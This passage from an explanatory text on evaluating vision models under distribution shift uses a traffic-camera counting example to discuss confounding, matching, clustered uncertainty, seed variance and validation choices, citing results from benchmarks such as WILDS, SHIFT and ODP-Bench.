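| Outside rush hour | 2 | 2 | 900 | 300 |
| Rush hour | 5 | 5 | 100 | 700 |
| All images | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Rain makes no difference at either time of day, but the weather split shows a rise of 1.8 vehicles, or 78%, because 70% of the rainy images and only 10% of the dry ones were taken at rush hour. Adding more images from similar rainy afternoons would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

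Confounding can also hide an effect. If the rain had fallen on a quiet Sunday morning, the light traffic might have offset the errors that the rain caused.

### Comparing and matching the two sides

The first check is to compare the two sides by camera, hour, weekday, vehicle count and vehicle type. In the example, counting the rush-hour images is enough to reveal the problem.

Tan found such an imbalance when comparing how a model's scores changed on redeveloped and unchanged streets. Oakland supplied 202 of the unchanged locations but only 19 of the redeveloped ones, while Los Angeles supplied 54 and 104, so a simple comparison of the two groups would partly have measured differences between the cities. Within cities, redevelopment raised the score for how enclosed a street looks by 0.19 points out of 10. When Tan compared only streets photographed in the same months, the rise was 0.07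 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. The loss of greenery hardly changed, going from 0.35 to 0.31 points. However, only 92 of the 224 redevelopment cases had unchanged streets from the same months, so the same-month estimates are less precise.

Two test sets can overlap very little and still test related factors. In the driving splits by Navarro and colleagues, the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and the most dangerous scenes overlap far less than they would by chance, so the two properties are related. By a rough calculation, the most dangerous scenes make up 17% of the seen scenes in the irrelevant-road-user split, but only 2% of its test set. This may be another reason the collision rate fell on that test set. The road-layout test set overlaps with each of the other two by 9%, about what one would expect if the properties were unrelated.

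If the sides differ, the designer can match them. In the invented example, the designer would draw from each side 300 images taken outside rush hour and 100 taken during it. The average error would then be 2.75 on both sides.

Reweighting keeps all the images. Each rainy image from outside rush hour counts as three images, and each rainy rush-hour image counts as one seventh of an image. Rush hour then has the same 10% share as on the dry side, and the rainy error becomes 2.3. However, the uneven weights make the average less reliable, as if it came from about 370 rainy images instead of 1,000.

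Both methods can correct only for properties that someone recorded. Tan tried to predict how much a model's scores would differ between two photographs of the same unchanged street. Tan used six image measurements, such as brightness and contrast, plus the time between the photographs and the difference in season. These explained at most 7.5% of the variation in any score, and for ten of the twelve scores they did worse than guessing the average.

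Matching also needs some images of each kind in both the ID and OOD data. CityCam's weather split has no ID images from after 2 pm, so it has no dry rush hour to match with the rainy one. The designer needs a dry afternoon from another day as a control, with the same cameras and hours, and preferably the same weekday. The designer must keep that afternoon out of training and should test the same counter on it.

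In the example, a dry afternoon with the same share of rush-hour images would also give an error of 4.1, so rain adds nothing. If the dry afternoon's error were 3.0 instead, 0.7 of the 1.8-vehicle rise would come from the afternoon and 1.1 from the rain. CityCam covers four weeks and has weather tags, so it may well contain several suitable dry afternoons.

### A planner for sites, tasks and people

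Designers can also reduce confounding when choosing groups, by holding out one factor only if the others remain well represented in training. In *ARGaze*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a split planner for EgoExo4D, a video collection that includes recordings from head-worn cameras. Their model predicts where the wearer is looking. After they removed clips without valid gaze data, 49,489 samples remained, covering 43 tasks, 12 recording sites and 377 people.

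The planner first looks for groups it can safely hold out. A site qualifies if most of its tasks also appear at several other sites. A task qualifies if its recordings cover several sites and people. A person qualifies if they have enough samples and their tasks and sites are similar to other people's. The planner chose two sites, three tasks (cooking noodles, cooking tomato and eggs, and taking a Covid-19 rapid test) and several people with many recordings.

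The planner then assigns the samples in a fixed order. All samples from the two sites go into the site test. The remaining samples of the three tasks go into the task test, and any samples still left from the chosen people go into the participant test. The planner draws an ID test and a validation set from the rest, each with the same mix of tasks and sites as the training data. Every recording session stays within a single set, and the same trained model is evaluated on all four tests.

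The table gives F1 scores in percent. The "fixed guess" ignores the image and apparently relies on where people in the dataset usually look.

| Test | Samples | Fixed guess | ARGaze | ARGaze's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4,970 | 59.84 | 70.58 | 10.74 |
| New sites | 4,970 | 64.35 | 69.56 | 5.21 |
| New tasks | 4,970 | 62.88 | 71.10 | 8.22 |
| New participants | 834 | 65.10 | 68.22 | 3.12 |

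ARGaze loses little on new sites and participants, and gains half a point on new tasks. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned attention patterns that carry over to new situations. But the fixed guess does 3 to 5 points better on the held-out tests than on the ID test, so gaze there must be more predictable. ARGaze's lead over the fixed guess shrinks on all three held-out tests, and on new participants it falls by more than two thirds.

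The mix of activities also explains the gain on new tasks. The task test is almost entirely cooking, one of the easiest activities for the model. On cooking alone, ARGaze scores 71.81 in the ID test and 71.16 in the task test, so the half-point gain becomes a loss of 0.65. The tasks aren't completely new either, since the training set includes other cooking.

At new sites, the score rises slightly for cooking but falls from 71.22 to 68.17 for bike repair and from 70.59 to 64.71 for health tasks. Reweighting the ID scores to match the mix of activities in the new-site test widens the gap between ID and new-site scores from 1.0 to about 1.7 points.

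The order of removal decides where a sample goes if it is new in more than one way. A recording of someone cooking noodles at a held-out site goes into the site test, although the training set has no noodle cooking. Anyone recorded only at that site is also new to the model. The site test therefore mixes new places with new tasks and people. The task test contains no held-out sites but can include held-out people, and only the participant test has neither new sites nor new tasks. If the Covid-19 test counts as a health task, some of the large drop for health at new sites may come from the task instead of the site.

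If the planner had started by holding out tasks, the site test would have contained only familiar tasks. A designer could also put samples that are new in two ways in a separate test, which would show whether the two changes together lower performance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### A camera can turn

Splitting by camera number assumes that a camera keeps the same view. Many traffic cameras can pan, tilt and zoom, and operators turn them to see something else, such as an emergency.

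Zuo and colleagues therefore measured how often each camera kept its usual view. Their program finds about 2,000 distinctive points in each image and matches them between pairs of images from the same camera. It then estimates how to move, turn or stretch one image to fit the other. If enough points fit and the rotation is no more than 10 degrees, it links the two images. Each group of linked images is a view, and the largest group is the camera's usual view.

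More than half of the cameras kept a fixed view. Most of the others kept their usual view in 20% to 90% of the images, and very few fell below that. The program discards images from all other views before it measures traffic. It may still miss some changes of view, such as a zoom or a level pan, because its angle measures rotation and ignores scale. Zuo and colleagues report that it wrongly merges fewer than 4% of image pairs.

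When a training camera turns towards another street, its images still count as ID because they have the same camera number, even though the model has never seen that street. These images raise the error on the ID test, so the increase in error on new cameras looks smaller. Grouping images by both camera and view avoids this.

If operators turn cameras towards emergencies, keeping only the usual view discards images that probably show more accidents and blocked lanes than the rest. A test on unusual views would then measure the effect of those events as well as the effect of a new angle.

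### Changing one condition at a time

Real archives contain only the combinations of conditions that happened to occur, but in a simulator the designer can choose them. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested driving models in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings. The tests changed up to three of five factors at a time: road type, season, weather, time of day and the other road users. On average, moving from the countryside to the city and from day to night each lowered success by about 31%. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain lowered it by 7%. With a recording of a real rainy evening, a designer could easily have attributed the much larger effect of darkness to the rain.

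Separate effects don't simply add up. These are the success rates, in percent, of a model trained only on dry summer days in the countryside:

| Test location | Dry day | Dry night | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 100.0 | 92.1 | – |
| City | 60.6 | 84.8 | 80.7 |

By day, the model's success rate was 39.4 points lower in the city than in the countryside. In the countryside, it was 7.9 points lower at night than by day. If the two losses added up, the success rate in the city at night would be 52.7%, but it was 84.8%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights make edges easier to see. But the model also did 20 points better in the city in rain than in dry weather, and rain is unlikely to make driving easier. The dry daytime city scenes were probably harder for another reason, such as the route. Scenes with matching labels can still come from different streets, so this kind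 of simulation doesn't remove confounding completely.

Another option is to hand-pick real photographs. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) searched the web for photographs of familiar objects with something unusual about them, and discarded those in which more than one thing was unusual. A standard network's accuracy was 85.2% on ordinary images, 78.7% in unfamiliar settings and 73.8% with unfamiliar poses. With both changes it was 60.7%, a loss of 24.5 points, compared with 17.9 for the two separate losses added together. If rain and dusk amplify each other in this way, there is no single correct way to divide a rainy evening's errors between them.

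The photographs are real, but there are only about 52 for each combination of object and unusual property. The ones with unfamiliar settings come from a web search, while the ordinary test images come from existing datasets, so the source changes along with the setting.

### Simulated and artificial weather

A fully simulated dataset can remove the correlation between rain and rush hour. For *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues generated 2.5 million driving frames in which every combination of conditions is equally common. When they trained an object detector only on clear daytime scenes, its score fell from 46.9 on such scenes to 41.3 in rain, 21.0 in fog and 15.4 at night. Heavy traffic is no more common in rain than in clear weather in this dataset, so it can't explain the lower score in rain.

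Simulation allows this control but is less realistic. Sun and colleagues compared their results with the real driving videos in BDD100K and found that models ranked similarly and lost accuracy under similar conditions, but the size of an effect can be very different. For a network that labels every pixel, the calibration error rose from 3.3% on clear days to 64.3% in rain in the simulation, but fell from 9.6% to 7.7% in the real videos. At night it was high in both, at 64.7% in the simulation and 48.6% in the real videos. The real videos have confounders, but a designer who relied on the simulation alone would probably overestimate how much rain damages calibration.

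Adding artificial weather to a real photograph gives even tighter control, because the street, the vehicles and the correct count all stay the same, but it leaves out how rain changes traffic. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether models that cope well with artificial damage also cope well with real bad conditions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night.

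Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models, though not for all of them. Artificial frost predicted scores in real fog (correlation 0.68) better than artificial fog did, so some of the overall correlation may arise simply because strong models do well on everything. Even a high correlation doesn't show that artificial and real snow lower scores by the same amount.

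An artificial effect can change an image in the opposite direction from the real effect. Tan compared artificial effects with 4,000 street photographs that people had labelled by condition. Added glare made images brighter, but photographs with real glare were darker and had less contrast than clear-weather ones, perhaps because cameras reduce exposure when they face a bright light. Making the artificial glare stronger made it less realistic.

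Tan's first rain effect drew falling streaks, which made images sharper, although real rainy photographs are softer. Tan replaced the streaks with overcast light, a reflective wet road, haze and drops on the lens. For CityCam, a designer could compare the brightness, contrast and sharpness of images with artificial rain against the real images from camera 164 after 4 pm before using the effect to test a counter.

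## How far can a result from a few cameras or one afternoon be trusted?

Even a split without leakage or confounding can mislead if it holds out only a few groups, such as cameras or days. If vehicles are hard to count at a junction, they are hard to count in nearly all of its frames, so 4,000 frames from one camera are much weaker evidence about New York's other cameras than one frame from each of 4,000 cameras. The sample size for a claim about new cameras is therefore the number of cameras held out, and for a claim about rainy days it is the number of rainy days.

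### How many independent images is a camera worth?

Survey statisticians correct for grouping with a quantity called the design effect. Suppose n images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two images from the same group. The average error is then only as precise as an average over

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. The correlation ρ is also the share of the variance in errors that lies between groups. If the cameras' average errors have a standard deviation of 1 vehicle, and the errors at any one camera have a standard deviation of 3, then ρ = 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1.

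Each side of CityCam's Camera-Shift split has about 20,000 images from five cameras, or 4,000 per camera. With the illustrative ρ of 0.1,

n_eff = 20,000 / (1 + 3,999 × 0.1) ≈ 50

The standard error of the average is then about 0.45 vehicles, 20 times what a formula for independent images would give. More frames from the same cameras hardly help:

| Cameras | Images | Effective images |
|---|---|---|
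| 5 | 500 | 46 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 489 |

A city paying for annotations to test a counter should therefore annotate images from more cameras. The real within-camera correlation, ρ, could be quite different for CityCam. The 20,000 images would be equivalent to 488 independent images if ρ were 0.01, and to 10 if it were 0.5.

The rainy afternoon is a harder case because its 2,500 OOD images come from a single day. With a ρ of 0.1 between images from the same day, they would count as about 10 independent images, while ten rainy days with 100 images each would count as about 92. But estimating ρ requires comparing several rainy days, so nobody can calculate an interval for rain in general from this split. Having three cameras doesn't solve the problem, since they filmed the same rain. Retraining the ordinary ensemble five times gave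 an OOD NLL of 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.09, but this only measures how much retraining changes the result for that afternoon, not how much the result would change in another storm.

### Resampling cameras instead of frames

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. It draws a new sample of the same size from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Drawing whole cameras rather than individual frames keeps each camera's frames together.

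Suppose five held-out cameras have average errors of 2.0, 2.4, 3.1, 3.5 and 5.0 vehicles, for an overall average of 3.2. Each camera has 4,000 frames, and the spread within cameras is the same as before.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Resampling frames | 3.16 to 3.24 |
| Resampling cameras | 2.4 to 4.2 |
| t-interval from the five camera averages | 1.8 to 4.6 |

With so few cameras, even the second interval is too narrow. The t-interval is wider because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread between cameras from only five values.

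Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, resampled whole groups to compare two ways of tuning a classifier. The 14 held-out groups were four wildlife-camera locations and ten car interiors. Zaveri trained each chosen model up to five times, but notes that five runs on 14 groups are not 70 independent observations. The average difference was 0.1 points, but differences in individual groups ranged from a gain of 2.7 at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 in one car.

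Publishing each group's score lets readers see such differences and calculate their own intervals, though some of the spread will be due to chance. In the product-review dataset in WILDS, average accuracy was 71.9%, but individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. The reviewer at the 10th percentile had 53.8% accuracy. Koh and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so most of the shortfall reflects real differences between reviewers.

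### Rotating the held-out cameras

Each round, Camera-Shift draws five cameras from ten. There are 252 possible draws, but the MaxWEnt comparison ran only three and the DARE comparison five. The rounds are not independent samples of New York's cameras, because every round uses the same ten cameras and two random draws share 2.5 on average.

Let s be the standard deviation of scores between cameras, and suppose a camera's score doesn't depend on which others were in training. The average over five held-out cameras then varies between rounds by

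s · √(1/5 − 1/10) = 0.32s

The average over five cameras drawn afresh from the whole city would vary by s/√5, or 0.45s. With more rounds, the usual standard error understates the uncertainty even more, because it divides the spread by the square root of the number of rounds R. The ten cameras are only a sample of the city's cameras, and more rounds don't add any. The usual standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(R + 1), which is 2 for three rounds and 2.4 for five.

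In the MaxWEnt comparison by de Mathelin and colleagues, the ordinary ensemble's AUROC on new cameras was 52.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three rounds. The usual standard error is then 2.8 points and the corrected one about 5.7, so the 58.5% for MaxWEnt without SVD is not clearly better. MaxWEnt-SVD reached 96.9%, and the choice of cameras is very unlikely to explain a lead that large, at least among cameras like these ten. The standard deviation for a single MaxWEnt network without SVD is listed as 0.0 on all three CityCam splits, which looks wrong and suggests that the network was run only once.

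Koh and colleagues rotate the test countries in a dataset for estimating the wealth of African villages from satellite images. The dataset covers only 23 countries, so they use five rounds, each with a different set of four or five test countries. They warn that the spread between rounds can make the difference between two methods look less certain than it is, because some countries are harder for every method. Comparing the methods within each round removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

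### Training the same network again

Scores also vary when the data stay the same. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. Accuracy at the test hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With that much variation, the averages of two equally good methods would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time with three runs each, and about 8% of the time with ten. They therefore ask for ten seeds on this dataset and three on most others. On iWildCam, the standard deviation of the OOD macro F1 was only 1.3 points.

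More seeds make the result for one hospital more precise, but they can't show whether it holds at another. These are the average accuracies, in percent, of ordinary training and three methods meant to cope with new groups:

| Training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 |

Ordinary training ranks last at the held-out validation hospital and first at the held-out test hospital. The small differences at the validation hospital could be chance, but at the test hospital CORAL scores 10.8 points below ordinary training, which is more than three times the standard error of that difference. Testing only at the validation hospital would not have revealed this gap.

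### Which images should guide tuning?

Developers use validation images to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) sets out what they assume about deployment when they do this. Developers who validate on ID images assume that future images will resemble the training images, while those who validate on OOD images assume that settings which work on one set of unseen groups will also work on the next. Developers can also choose the settings that do best on the test group itself, but *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing activities from wearable sensors, warns that this leaks test information and inflates the scores.

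ID validation suits a city that will keep its five cameras, and OOD validation suits one that keeps adding more. WILDS uses OOD validation, and Koh and colleagues compared the two:

| Dataset | OOD score, ID tuning | OOD score, OOD tuning | ID-OOD gap, ID tuning | ID-OOD gap, OOD tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 | 70.3 | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 31.9 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 24.6 |
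| Product reviews, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.8 | 18.2 | 18.1 |

On Camelyon17, the choice of validation data changes the gap by 10 points, although more than half of that comes from a lower ID score. On the other datasets, the choice matters little.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for coping with new groups is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In its experiments, carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods tested. ID validation also led to better OOD scores than OOD validation, the opposite of the WILDS result. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because WILDS has many more groups, while the earlier datasets have a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) fits this explanation.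 In its tests on new combinations of familiar properties, ID validation usually worked better than OOD validation based on a single held-out combination.

Zaveri tested a compromise rule that first keeps the 16 of 64 combinations of settings with the best ID validation scores. It then holds out each training group in turn and picks the settings with the highest average score minus the standard deviation between groups. Compared with ID validation alone, the rule raised accuracy on the 14 new groups by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. The rule did better on five groups and worse on nine. The extra training runs produced no reliable gain, though the result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

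The choice of validation data can also favour one method over another. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023), switching to in-distribution validation improved the results of most competing methods but slightly worsened those of one of the paper's own.

The CityCam detection scores may have a similar problem. De Mathelin and colleagues tune the competing methods by their NLL on ID validation images, while MaxWEnt uses a fixed setting for the strength of its entropy reward. Yet they also argue that ID validation doesn't favour methods with good uncertainty on OOD data. For example, dropout with a higher rate might have detected new cameras better but scored worse on ID validation. The ordinary ensemble has no such setting to tune, so this can't explain its low score. A fairer comparison would tune every method on two or three cameras kept out of both training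 and testing, though with only ten cameras this would leave fewer for the test.

### One public test set, many attempts

A separate validation set protects the test only if developers don't use the test scores to decide what to try next. Suppose 20 teams submit equally good methods to the Camelyon17 leaderboard, each with ten seeds. Each team's average has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best of the 20 scores can be expected to be nearly 4 points above its true level. More seeds would reduce this overestimate, but they wouldn't stop developers from gradually choosing methods that happen to suit one hospital's slides, a risk Koh and colleagues warn about for datasets with few test groups.

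*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* points out that methods with more settings benefit most from tuning on test data. To avoid reusing test results, Zaveri developed the selection rule on two datasets, fixed it, and only then tested it on two new ones. A city could do the same by setting aside the recordings from a few cameras until it has chosen its counting system.

### Does a result carry over to another shift?

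A city would depend less on old test results if it could predict a model's accuracy at a new camera from unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for this on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts with labelled ID images. If a classifier is right on 80% of them, ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of the images exceed. If 60% of the images from a new camera exceed that level, the predicted accuracy there is 60%.

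Yu and colleagues use rank correlation to check whether each method ranks the models correctly. A correlation of 1 means the predicted order matches the true order, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the predicted order is reversed. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement between models | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
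| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| TerraIncognita | New cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |

The method based on agreement between models is nearly perfect on artificial damage, but on Camelyon17 it tends to rank worse models higher. Real shifts are not always harder, since nine of the ten methods also work on the new backgrounds in NICO++. The cutoff of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and ATC narrowly misses it on iWildCam. Still, all ten methods have difficulty with both wildlife-camera datasets, so success on artificially blurred images is poor evidence that a method will work at new cameras. A city also can't learn from a correct ranking how large its counter's errors will be, and none of the 29 datasets involves counting.

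Results for training methods don't carry over reliably either. CORAL slightly raised the OOD score on iWildCam but had the lowest OOD score on Camelyon17. In CityCam, MaxWEnt-SVD with five networks beats the best method without SVD by 38 points of AUROC on new cameras, but by only 8 on buses and 6 on the rainy afternoon. It stayed ahead in all three tests, but someone who had seen only the camera result would have expected a much larger lead in the rain.
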